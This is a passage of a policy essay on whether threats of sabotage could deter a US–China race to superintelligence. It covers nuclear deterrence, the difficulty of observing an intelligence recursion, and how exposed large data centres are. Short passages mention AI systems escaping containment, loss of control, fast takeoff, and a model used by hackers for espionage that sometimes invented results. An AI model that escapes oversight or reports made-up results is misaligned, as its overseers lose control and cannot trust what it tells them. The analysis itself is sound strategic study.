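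Fearon also argues that nuclear weapons turn a conflict between major powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually bid higher than a rival that only wants to dominate it, and this should hold for AGI-backed coercion as well as invasion.

AGI could end this protection only if it gave its owner a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. To disarm the enemy, the attacker would have to find and destroy several submarines at the same moment, along with truck-mounted missile launchers, bombers that the enemy can hide or keep in the air, and buried weapons. Better analysis would help with the search, but success would still depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as intended in an operation that nobody could rehearse.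 Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success.

Destroying all of a state's launchers is difficult even when each one is very likely to be destroyed. In a hypothetical case, if a state has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13 percent. On average, two launchers survive.

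The defender can also make the search harder. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues in his 2023 book on AI and nuclear war that combining the data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer, and that decoys can make the problem arbitrarily harder. A worried state could hide weapons on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the enemy's own country. Andrew Lim, who has written with Fearon on deterrence, suggested to him that if AGI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's submarine hunters could not follow.

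A cyberattack might disable a nuclear arsenal, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim restored its communications. States already keep much of their nuclear command equipment off outside networks. They could isolate it more strictly and use printed code tables for the radio links they cannot avoid.

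Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and an enemy can overwhelm a defense with large numbers of missiles and cheap decoys. Even against an excellent missile shield, an enemy could deliver its bombs some other way. Fearon points out that smugglers bring in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them.

Fearon recognizes that someone can answer each of these points by imagining a more capable AI. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He writes that if a superintelligence can do anything physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, including one's own, because nobody could trust any government with such power. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do, such as predict an attack plan that a general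 chose by tossing coins in private, or make factories and armies adopt a brilliant design overnight.

Fearon's argument is strong on invasion and nuclear blackmail, which are what he sets out to discuss, but weaker on other things a government might fear. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, yet the proponents count a loss of control among the main reasons for sabotage, and China's missiles would be no help against a system that nobody in Washington controlled. He also expects AGI to make political subversion easier. He thinks this would lead to more distrust and division in society, and calls the idea that an AI could persuade huge majorities to share its owner's view "fanciful". The leaders of a one-party state might worry about subversion more than he does.

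### How AI might expose missiles and submarines

Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, mention advanced missile defenses, new kinds of drones and highly destructive cyberweapons, but they put more weight on speed. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop and field one breakthrough after another while its rivals were still responding to the first, and could probably dominate them completely. Mazarr notes that the original strategy compares the gap between such a state and its rivals to that between the conquistadors and the Aztecs and treats AI capabilities as generally favoring offense, but he finds that it never explains exactly how the balance of power would break down.

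Other writers have tried to explain how AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of rival views, includes scenarios in which cyberattacks disable an enemy's ability to retaliate and robot factories build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive and that the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. *Against racing to AGI* points to swarms of small drones that could attack command posts and to AI-based intelligence that could locate warheads and submarines. It concludes that every nuclear power will have to assume a growing risk of losing its arsenal, whether or not anyone plans to attack it.

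The most developed argument comes from Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) and a longer companion piece, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (a counterforce strike targets the enemy's weapons). Pimpale imagines the mid-2030s, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI. The leading systems need not be superintelligent, but they do most of the design and engineering work on existing technologies that are too expensive or slow to build in quantity, especially surveillance satellites and missile defenses.

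Pimpale describes an easier task for the attacker than Fearon does. Most nuclear forces sit at known bases in peacetime, so in a surprise attack only a few submarines at sea would be hard to find. Missile defense would then have to stop whatever survived. An imperfect first strike combined with imperfect missile defense comes much closer to disarming an enemy than either does alone. In the example of 200 launchers, suppose the attacker could also shoot down nine in ten of the surviving missiles. If each launcher carries one missile, its chance of landing a weapon falls from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, and the chance that no missile gets through rises from 13 percent to about 82 percent.

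This is a problem for Fearon, who mostly considers the first strike and the defense separately. But the calculation assumes that each failure is independent, and real failures tend to happen together. If the attacker had misunderstood how sound travels in one stretch of ocean, every submarine there might survive. An 18 percent chance of losing at least one city would also deter most leaders. Pimpale says he is assessing technical, not political, feasibility. He adds that present missile defenses fall far short, since the United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles.

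Research on submarines favors Fearon for now. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, an article in *International Security*, Eli Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI-assisted processing of passive sonar, which listens for submarines without sending out a signal, offers a real but gradual improvement. He judged that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to the missile submarines that can survive today.

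Those who expect AI to speed up science would reply that the analysis should look beyond the near term. A paper that OpenAI hosts asks readers to suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. A decade of such research would equal a century at the old pace, and navies plan submarines over decades. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's Columbia class. Construction of the first submarine began in 2020 and is due to end in 2031, and the Navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. The tenfold speedup is an assumption, though, and faster research would also help engineers make submarines quieter.

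Even a government that accepted Pimpale's scenario would have alternatives to attacking the leader's AI projects. Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a disarming capability. During that time the threatened state could build more missiles, keep more submarines at sea or seek allies and treaties. He expects the leader to overcome such countermeasures faster than the threatened state could devise them. If he is right, that state would have some reason to attack the AI projects instead. But building more missiles is familiar and much less risky than bombing data centers, so a frightened government would probably try that first.

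### Whether there would be a decisive moment

Mazarr doubts the timing assumed in the MAIM argument, in which a sudden "grab for strategic monopoly" must be stopped before it succeeds. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, over a longer period than many enthusiasts predict, so there would be no single moment when anyone could gain hegemony.

Mazarr also expects advanced AI to arrive unevenly. An AI might be far better than people at writing software but only somewhat better at military strategy or biology, because events in those fields have too many interacting causes for intelligence alone to work out. When AI does make a discovery, scientists still have to validate it and factories have to make the product, which takes years. Developers' methods may also diverge. Mazarr thinks they will probably need approaches beyond today's language models, and he expects computing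 power to depend as much on how engineers link chips together as on the chips themselves. On this view, the United States might lead China in some fields and trail it in others, so neither would face a rival that was ahead in everything.

In their chapter of the Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe similarly do not expect any major power to reach important milestones substantially before the others. Any lead would also be uncertain in size and duration, so the leading state would be cautious about using it to overturn the international order.

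Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could produce such a leap, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this. Mazarr gives reasons to expect gradual progress in the wider economy, but says little about a laboratory that improves its own software at machine speed. Even a sudden gain in software, though, would have to go through the testing and manufacturing he describes before it threatened a state's submarines.

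Delaney thinks the MAIM argument works best for a transition lasting months to years, because a slower one would leave the rival close behind with nothing to fear, and a faster one might be over before the rival reacts. He also argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not give the United States supremacy, because what counts is the size of the gap. Uneven progress reassures a rival only if the leader's strengths lie in harmless areas. A breakthrough confined to sonar or missile defense would frighten a nuclear power much more than a broad lead in commercial software.

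### What leaders believe, and what Chinese experts are said to think

Fearon and Pimpale disagree about AI's potential capabilities, but a government would decide whether to attack based on its own beliefs about them. This is the main theme of Karl Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House volume. He writes that an AI race would cause a war that would not otherwise happen only if it gave leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then failed. Both depend on what leaders expect. A government might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that such a government could feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

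A government might also fail to recognize a real danger, and would then have no motive to act on it. Delaney reports that influential people in China appear more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. If they are wrong, the United States might build superintelligence while China was still pursuing other designs. He adds that spies can report what a laboratory has built far more easily than they can foresee its effects.

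English-language evidence about Chinese expert opinion is mostly secondhand. According to Mazarr, most reports on official perceptions agree that Chinese experts do not expect China to face a profound strategic disadvantage soon. They view the competition as gradual, care as much about using AI as about having the best model, and think open models will increase China's influence abroad over the long run. If this summary is accurate, the main condition for a Chinese MAIM threat is currently missing.

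More recent evidence suggests that Chinese officials are growing more concerned. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) reports that in September China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and that the country's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping the closed environments meant to contain them. These worries about hacking and accidents fall well short of a belief that the state's survival is at stake, but they could grow into one.

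Hendrycks and Khoja argue that outsiders should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. That is a sensible default for planners, but an alert analyst in Beijing could reasonably decide to let the Americans go first. Mueller describes such a "fast follower" strategy, in which China would expect to be better at using AGI once someone else had paid to invent it. Sabotage would then destroy research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control and use a system built by a private company. Delaney counters that China has fewer advanced chips, so even a stolen copy of the best American model might not let it keep up.

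Russia has no AI industry comparable to China's with which to follow a rival's lead. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in that position might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. But Russia's very large nuclear arsenal gives it less reason than China to fear a disarming strike.

Mueller adds that much of what leaders hear about AGI comes from companies and individuals who attract investment by making it sound transformative. Leaders in Beijing may take claims meant for investors in California as a warning.

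### Delaney's estimate, reworked

These disagreements mainly concern the first of Delaney's three premises, that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gave this premise a 70 percent probability and the other two, effective Chinese sabotage and an American retreat, 60 percent each, for an overall estimate of about 25 percent.

The 70 percent looks high for a belief that Chinese experts reportedly don't hold, though Delaney expects China's awareness to grow as AI advances. He himself lists the difficulty of overcoming nuclear deterrence as the main reason against the premise. Someone more persuaded by Fearon and Mazarr might put it at 30 percent, and the product falls to

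0.30 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.108,

or about 11 percent. To get back to 25 percent from there, the other two premises would each have to be about 92 percent likely.

The premises are connected, though Delaney calls them "largely independent". For example, he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. His multiplication doesn't require independence, because he defines each later probability as conditional on what comes before. Independence does matter when someone changes one number and leaves the others alone, as in the calculation above.

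| Situation | China fears ruin | China sabotages | US backs down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimate | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| China is less likely to be afraid | 30% | 60% | 60% | 11% |
| China is less likely to be afraid, but more determined if it is | 30% | 80% | 60% | 14% |
| The US convincingly threatens severe retaliation | 70% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

Only the first row's figures are Delaney's; the others are illustrations. The third row reflects the likelihood that a skeptical government would need dramatic evidence to change its mind, such as a successful test of a new missile defense. After seeing it, that government might be more willing to act than one that had worried vaguely for years. In the last row, China is as afraid as Delaney supposes, but the result is as low as if it were much less afraid, because an American threat affects both what China dares to do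 and how Washington would respond.

Even a government convinced that a rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage might not expect ruin. Delaney distinguishes between being able to win any confrontation and being able to win it with negligible losses. A United States that could win, but only with serious losses, might still leave China alone to avoid losing trade or a few cities. But Chinese leaders would be relying on American restraint, and he notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it saw as challenging its core interests.

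### When governments considered attacking a major power's program

In three cases during the nuclear age, a great power considered using force to stop another large country's weapons program, but none led to an attack.

The United States first considered preventive attack against the Soviet Union. Soon after the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Officials kept considering the idea after the first Soviet test in 1949. NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that called for a large American military buildup, rejected preventive war. It judged that an atomic attack was unlikely to make the Kremlin surrender, that the Soviet army would still be able to overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find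 such a war repugnant. In 1953 President Eisenhower still wondered privately whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favorable moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had ruled out preventive war as policy.

Washington next considered action against China's nuclear program. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Nikita Khrushchev about joining or tolerating it, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the following spring concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks and political costs of an attack. American officials were also unsure they had located all the relevant facilities, and they knew China could rebuild. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

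In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened China after their troops had fought on the border. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear installations. China by then had a small arsenal and few means of delivering it. Moscow could not be sure of destroying every weapon, and it risked a hostile American reaction and a long war with the world's most populous country. Historians still disagree about whether the threat was a bluff, but Chinese leaders took it seriously enough to leave Beijing for a time that October and agree to the border talks Moscow wanted.

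The 1969 crisis supports the proponents on one point, since the threat of an attack won a concession. But in all three cases the governments held back even though the target had few nuclear weapons or none. A state considering a strike on American or Chinese data centers today would face a far larger arsenal. It would also have the same doubts about whether it could find every target and whether the victim would rebuild. The proponents can fairly answer that Washington held back in 1964 partly because it judged a Chinese bomb to be tolerable. A government that believed it was about to lose its own deterrent would not have that reason to hold back. Covert sabotage would also be a much smaller step than the bombing raids that Kennedy and Johnson considered.

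The cases also differ from MAIM because each time the stronger power was considering an attack on the weaker one, whereas MAIM usually involves the laggard attacking the leader. Mueller points out that a state that had already developed AGI might also attack to keep its advantage, and the American debates are closer to that danger. In the late 1940s, the Soviet Union was the laggard and faced an American nuclear monopoly. Stalin had no good way to strike American laboratories. He relied on spies and his own crash program, and had a bomb within four years.

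Moscow faced a similar worry in the 1980s. Pimpale writes that a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might allow the United States to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos, and the US Navy could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. The Soviet Union did not attack the American program but deployed new missiles on trucks and trains, where they were harder to find. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a case where strategic desperation did lead a state into a disastrous war. But Japan was already fighting in China and running short of oil under an American embargo, whereas a government alarmed by a rival's AI would be reacting to a forecast.

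## Could a rival tell when to strike?

Even if Beijing believed that an American superintelligence would end China's independence, it would still have to know that the Americans were close to building one. In TIME, the proponents wrote that the emergency comes when a country is "on the cusp of wielding superintelligent AI". Their critics doubt that anyone outside the project could recognize that point, and some doubt that the people inside it could.

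The proponents' best candidate for an observable line is the intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja count only fully autonomous AI research as a recursion, not research in which AI assists people. A laboratory whose scientists use AI to write code has clearly not started one, and a laboratory that runs thousands of AI researchers without human direction clearly has. But a company could spend a long time between these two stages. Delaney describes how the leader might exploit this through "salami-slicing", expanding its computing capacity and training runs a little at a time so that no single step seems worth a war.

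Even proponents reject vaguer lines. In his Lawfare interview, Hendrycks said that governments should talk about specific capabilities because terms like AGI cover too much. An AI, he said, might be writing mathematics papers well before a robot can fold laundry. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a rival threatened with sabotage for reaching "AGI" would not know what to avoid.

### The air filters of 1949

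Rehman, in his Modern War Institute essay, calls this the problem of "threshold observability" and contrasts it with the first Soviet atomic test, held in secret in Kazakhstan in 1949. In the following days and weeks, British and American weather planes collected radioactive dust from the air with special paper filters. Still, some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. Rehman doubts that the first superintelligence will leave any such trace. He expects people to accept its existence only gradually, especially if it doesn't resemble human intelligence.

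The episode weakens the case for MAIM more than Rehman's contrast suggests, because the filters detected a bomb that already worked. A threat of sabotage is useful only before the project succeeds, and American intelligence did badly at that stage. Three weeks after the test, the CIA was still circulating an estimate that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

Rehman also mentions Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. American intelligence had expected a Soviet satellite at about that time, and the shock was greatest among politicians and the public. But analysts alarmed by Soviet rocketry then predicted that Moscow would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Within a dozen years of missing a real Soviet breakthrough, Washington had also greatly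 overestimated Soviet progress.

His most recent example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model startled American officials and investors in January 2025 because it performed well and seemed to have cost much less than its American rivals. But DeepSeek had hidden little, having already released a preview of the model and a detailed report on the system it was built on. The surprise therefore came more from inattention than from secrecy, and a government that made AI its main intelligence target might do better.

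### What a rival could watch

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) made the fullest case that a rival could not tell well enough when to strike. Arnold considers MAIM a useful starting point but says it relies on three signals (computing power, chips and data centers) and pays too little attention to new algorithms, new model architectures, and ways of learning more from less data, which can matter as much. He would also track skilled people and energy.

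Each signal in this table can mislead in either direction. The chip stockpile and the unnoticed architecture are Arnold's examples, and the rest are illustrations.

| Signal | False alarm | Missed breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | The rival is stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service | A more efficient method needs far fewer chips |
| Data centers and electricity | A huge new site serves ordinary chatbot users | A company switches an existing site from customers to research |
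| Algorithms and architectures | A celebrated new method fails at larger scale | Spies never learn of a powerful new architecture |
| Scientists' activities | Staff disappear into a secret commercial product | AI systems do the work, so nobody has to move |
| Released models and test scores | A company has tuned its model to the tests | A company keeps its best model to itself |

Hendrycks and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They wanted states to learn to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody would attack a data center that only ran consumer services. Arnold doubts that either government would draw the distinction accurately and in time. In the Perry World House volume, Vaynman and Volpe explain that the distinction is hard to draw because the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, whereas nuclear programs have visible facilities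 with few other uses. To tell the uses of AI apart, an inspector would have to see deep into a country's economic and military secrets.

The number of projects makes it even harder for a rival to tell when to strike. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some spread over several sites, with more in Europe. The proponents expect AI-assisted verification to help once development becomes less centralized, but only in the far future. Arnold objects that the dangerous moment might come before the tools exist.

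A state that expected sabotage would also try to deceive its rivals. Arnold imagines China using advanced AI to help design a disinformation campaign that understates its progress, which would be a rational way to avoid attack. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could also deliberately make its AI progress hard to judge. MAIM therefore gives the leading state a motive to distort the signals that deterrence depends on.

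### What an alarm would be worth

Some invented numbers help show how much a government could learn from an imperfect signal. Suppose analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that a rival laboratory has begun a bid for dominance. Their indicator, perhaps a mix of power use, chip purchases and intercepted messages, catches 90 percent of real bids and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of harmless projects.

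Imagine 1,000 laboratories like this one. Fifty are making a bid, and the indicator catches 45 of them. It also goes off for 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Of the 140 alarms, 45 are right, which is about 32 percent. In general, if p is the probability of a bid before the alarm, h the share of real bids that the indicator catches and f the share of harmless projects that set it off,

P(bid, given an alarm) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

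If the analysts had started with a prior of 30 percent instead of 5, the same alarm would be right about 79 percent of the time. Two governments could therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In the small game used earlier to compare MAIM with MAD, a state that expected to lose 60 from an attack waited until it was 60 percent sure of a bid. After an alarm, that state would hold back if its prior was 5 percent and attack if it was 30 percent.

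False alarms weaken the evidence more than missed bids do. If the prior chance of a bid is again 5 percent, an indicator that caught every real bid would raise the chance that an alarm is right only from 32 to 34 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise it to about 83 percent. Adding a second indicator, as good as the first and independent of it, would raise it to 81 percent when both went off. But chip purchases and electricity use rise together whether a company is seeking dominance or building a cloud service, so the two together would be much weaker evidence. Arnold's longer list of signals is valuable mainly if the added ones have different innocent explanations.

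A rival watching a dozen laboratories is likely to get a false alarm even if none of them is doing anything wrong. If the false-alarm rate is 10 percent for each laboratory and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a single round of checks is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent.

MAIM's supporters would dispute the 10 percent, because a fleet of AI researchers would consume an unusual amount of computing power inside the company, and the company's staff would talk about it. The unsigned commenter who answered Wildeford and Delaney said that a recursion would probably take months and be "discernible". Supporters could add that at 32 percent a state does not have to bomb anything. It could demand an explanation or put more effort into spying, and either would do much less harm than a mistaken attack.

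Arnold would dispute that the indicator catches 90 percent of real bids, because a new architecture might not trigger it. If it caught only half, an alarm would be right about 21 percent of the time. Mazarr would probably lower the starting probability of a bid, since he expects no single moment at which anyone could seize dominance. If that probability were 1 percent and the indicator still caught 90 percent of bids, an alarm would be right about 8 percent of the time.

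All of these figures are guesses, and they would remain guesses in a real crisis. Nobody has ever observed a bid for superintelligence, so no intelligence service could measure how many such bids its indicator would catch.

### What the laboratories know about themselves

Spies inside a laboratory could avoid much of this by reading its plans. Delaney thinks China has strong reasons to follow American AI development closely and that American companies probably cannot stop it. Arnold agrees that security at Western laboratories is poor. He thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to penetrate because they have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance, though they often release models openly, which lets outsiders examine the finished product. This asymmetry suits MAIM in the usual scenario, where the United States leads and China has to monitor it. If China took the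 lead, the United States would find it harder to monitor Chinese progress.

Relying on espionage for stability also has drawbacks. Arnold points out that monitoring a project takes much the same access as stealing it, so the victim might treat monitoring as an attempt to win the race. The commenter was less worried about theft, calling it arguably a form of MAIM attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. If stolen models kept China close behind, Beijing would have less need to know exactly when the Americans were near a breakthrough.

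But even a perfect spy could learn only what the laboratory knows. The proponents' red line depends on the share of a company's research done by AI. Suppose a company published an estimate of that share, and it rose from 1 percent to 25 percent in six months. A foreign analyst could read the estimate but not check it, and a spy with access to the underlying records would still have to decide whether the company was counting the right things.

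Independent tests have a different weakness. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If a model becomes able to complete even the longest tasks in any such test, the test can still show that the model is very capable, but not how much more capable the next one is, which a rival would want to know.

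Outsiders can also ask an AI to do research and have experts judge the result. But they can test only the models available to them, and a recursion would probably start with models a company had not released.

Published figures like the one supposed above would help the proponents' case somewhat, since a rise from 1 percent to 25 percent in six months would certainly be noticeable. But 25 percent would be well short of full autonomy. Beijing would have to choose the figure at which it would act without knowing whether the next 25 percent of the work would be harder to automate than the first, or whether another company counted differently. Companies would also have good reason to stop publishing if a foreign government treated a rising figure as grounds for sabotage.

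### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never required precise lines. The American generals they cite did not specify how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. They add that laws use words like "reasonable" and people still obey them. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly what a jet must do before a NATO member shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew its jets would never be shot down.

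These examples show that uncertainty about the response can deter. In each of them, though, both sides know roughly what the forbidden act is. A blackout is obvious, and a border is a defined line, although countries can still dispute whether a jet crossed it. Turkey and Russia both had radar, but when Turkey shot down a Russian bomber in 2015, Turkey said the plane had been in its airspace for 17 seconds, and Russia said it had never entered. With AI, the rival would be uncertain about both the response and whether the act had occurred. An argument over whether a company's research had become "fully autonomous" would start with much less shared evidence.

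Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to clarify their red lines. They expect the lines to be ambiguous at first and become clearer through continuing talks, with early sabotage as a last resort for communicating them. Delaney similarly expects China to start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened.

Sabotage is a poor way to explain a rule, however. If China disrupted an American training run and let Washington know it was responsible, American officials would learn that Beijing objected, but they would have to guess whether it objected to the size of the run, the use of AI researchers or the secrecy. If they guessed wrong, the next run could provoke another attack even though they had tried to comply. A clear message sent with the attack would solve this, but China could have sent that message beforehand. Small attacks therefore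 seem better at showing resolve than at defining a limit.

They also take time, and the two sides disagree about how much a rival would have. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, which no intelligence service could follow. MIRI's Abecassis worried about a recursion lasting days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections run from months to years. Delaney also thinks a transition that long would probably be noticed, but says one large algorithmic discovery could catch China unawares. Months would be enough for a state that was already watching and had prepared its sabotage, but would leave little room for several rounds of attack, protest and negotiation.

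If a recursion proves too close to superintelligence, Hendrycks and Khoja would have states agree on earlier lines with wider safety margins, backed by inspections. An earlier line gives more warning, but more harmless projects would cross it. A limit on the size of training runs, for example, is fairly easy to check but would catch many companies that weren't seeking dominance. That might be acceptable if crossing the line led to an inspection, but it would be much more dangerous if it led to an attack.

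Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer they gave RAND, that the danger comes from the AI race itself. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the uncertainty, but it does not help a government that has adopted MAIM decide, on the evidence it has, whether to strike now.

### Whether speed would help

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the main danger is this uncertainty, more than AGI itself. Her Perry World House chapter describes a "pre-AGI zone" in which governments know that transformative AI is coming but cannot judge one another's capabilities, intentions or limits. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations alarm another that cannot tell them from preparations to attack. She compares the period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow led to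 crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps concludes that reaching AGI quickly, in a way that lets rivals observe progress, could be safer than a long approach that rivals can't see clearly. This puts her at odds with proponents of MAIM, who hope for some years of restraint. Without inspections, restraint would prolong the period she considers most dangerous. She also expects AGI to help once it exists, by forecasting how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

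Her argument depends heavily on openness, because speed alone would shorten the ambiguous period without making it any less ambiguous. She assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, even if companies keep their designs secret. To support this, she suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, but Arnold considers most of these signals unreliable. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival hides could be at a disadvantage, and that authoritarian governments might prefer secrecy.

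Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, considers the speed itself dangerous. He writes that competing companies cut corners. He notes that external testing before a release now lasts days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. The volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure would also make transparency, the condition Kreps relies on, less likely.

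Some invented figures illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the ambiguous period lasts ten years, with a 2 percent chance of war each year. The total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If racing halves the period to five years but doubles the annual risk to 4 percent, the total is 1 − 0.96⁵, which is also about 18 percent. Racing is safer only if it shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the annual risk. Kreps gives good reasons to think a shorter period would be better, but no reason to think racing would leave the annual risk unchanged.

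They also disagree about how much time racing could save. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, racing would save very little time, and governments would have hardly any time to set up the inspections that Kreps and MAIM's proponents both want.

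## Could sabotage stop a large AI program?

Even a state that knew exactly when to strike would have to do enough damage to stop the program. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think that only a nuclear attack could, because the attacker would have to hit "hundreds of AI-related targets". Hendrycks and colleagues, however, consider sabotage relatively easy, and Delaney describes today's computing power as "very centralized". RAND's number and Delaney's description can both be accurate, because the number fits an attempt to stop a whole country's AI industry, whereas the proponents usually have one dangerous project in mind.

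### How many sites hold the computing power

The research organization Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers. Its latest count covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Including cooling and other overheads, they could draw about 20 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The table lists the five largest, with computing power given as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

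| Site | Owner and main user | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The five largest sites have about 28 percent of the power in the database. The other 94 average 120 megawatts each, so an attacker that had destroyed the top five would need to destroy about 37 average-sized sites to eliminate the same amount of power again.

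The database also leaves out much of the industry. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. On the central estimate, the five largest sites hold roughly an eighth of the world total, and destroying all 99 sites in the database would leave about half. Most of the sites are in the United States, so the count is a poor guide to how many targets an American attacker would face in China.

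RAND's figure of hundreds of targets therefore looks about right for a whole country. A single company is much more exposed, because it may train its best models at only one or two of the sites in the table. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, which further shortens the list of frontier targets. But a government that believed superintelligence was at stake could order cloud companies to hand over chips that had been serving ordinary customers. An attacker that wanted to prevent this would also have to hit the data centers that house those chips, which would bring the list back to hundreds of targets.

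Computing power is becoming more concentrated in the largest sites, but training may come to depend less on any one of them. When Epoch AI opened the database, 13 large American sites held a total of about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Colossus 2 alone now has nearly 60 percent as much. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and each new largest site is a more valuable target. At the same time, Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. If developers can do this well, losing a site would slow a training run instead of ending it.

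An attacker would at least know where the data centers are, since Epoch AI's researchers find them with commercial satellite images and public permits, and an intelligence service could do better. Keeping the list current is harder. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle, but the newer figure puts it first. Epoch expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

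### What limits each kind of attack

A cyberattack avoids the problem of distance, but the victim can often repair the damage quickly. Developers save copies of a model while they train it. If an attack ruins a run and the last good copy is a day old, the developer loses a day of computing plus the time it takes to clean its systems. Quiet tampering could do more damage. If engineers miss a fault for three months, they may have to discard that work, and they may not know which saved copy is clean. Either way, the attacker probably cannot use the same route twice, because the victim will look for it and close it.

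Damage to equipment lasts longer than damage to data, because someone has to build and install replacements. It is also harder to inflict through a cyberattack, since the attacker needs detailed knowledge of a particular site, which may not apply to the next one. A state would need a dozen such operations to sabotage a dozen companies with different equipment.

Newer AI models help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes invented results. In a competition run by the American defense research agency DARPA, which ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in software and fixed 43 of them. Models have become better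 at both hacking and fixing software in 2026.

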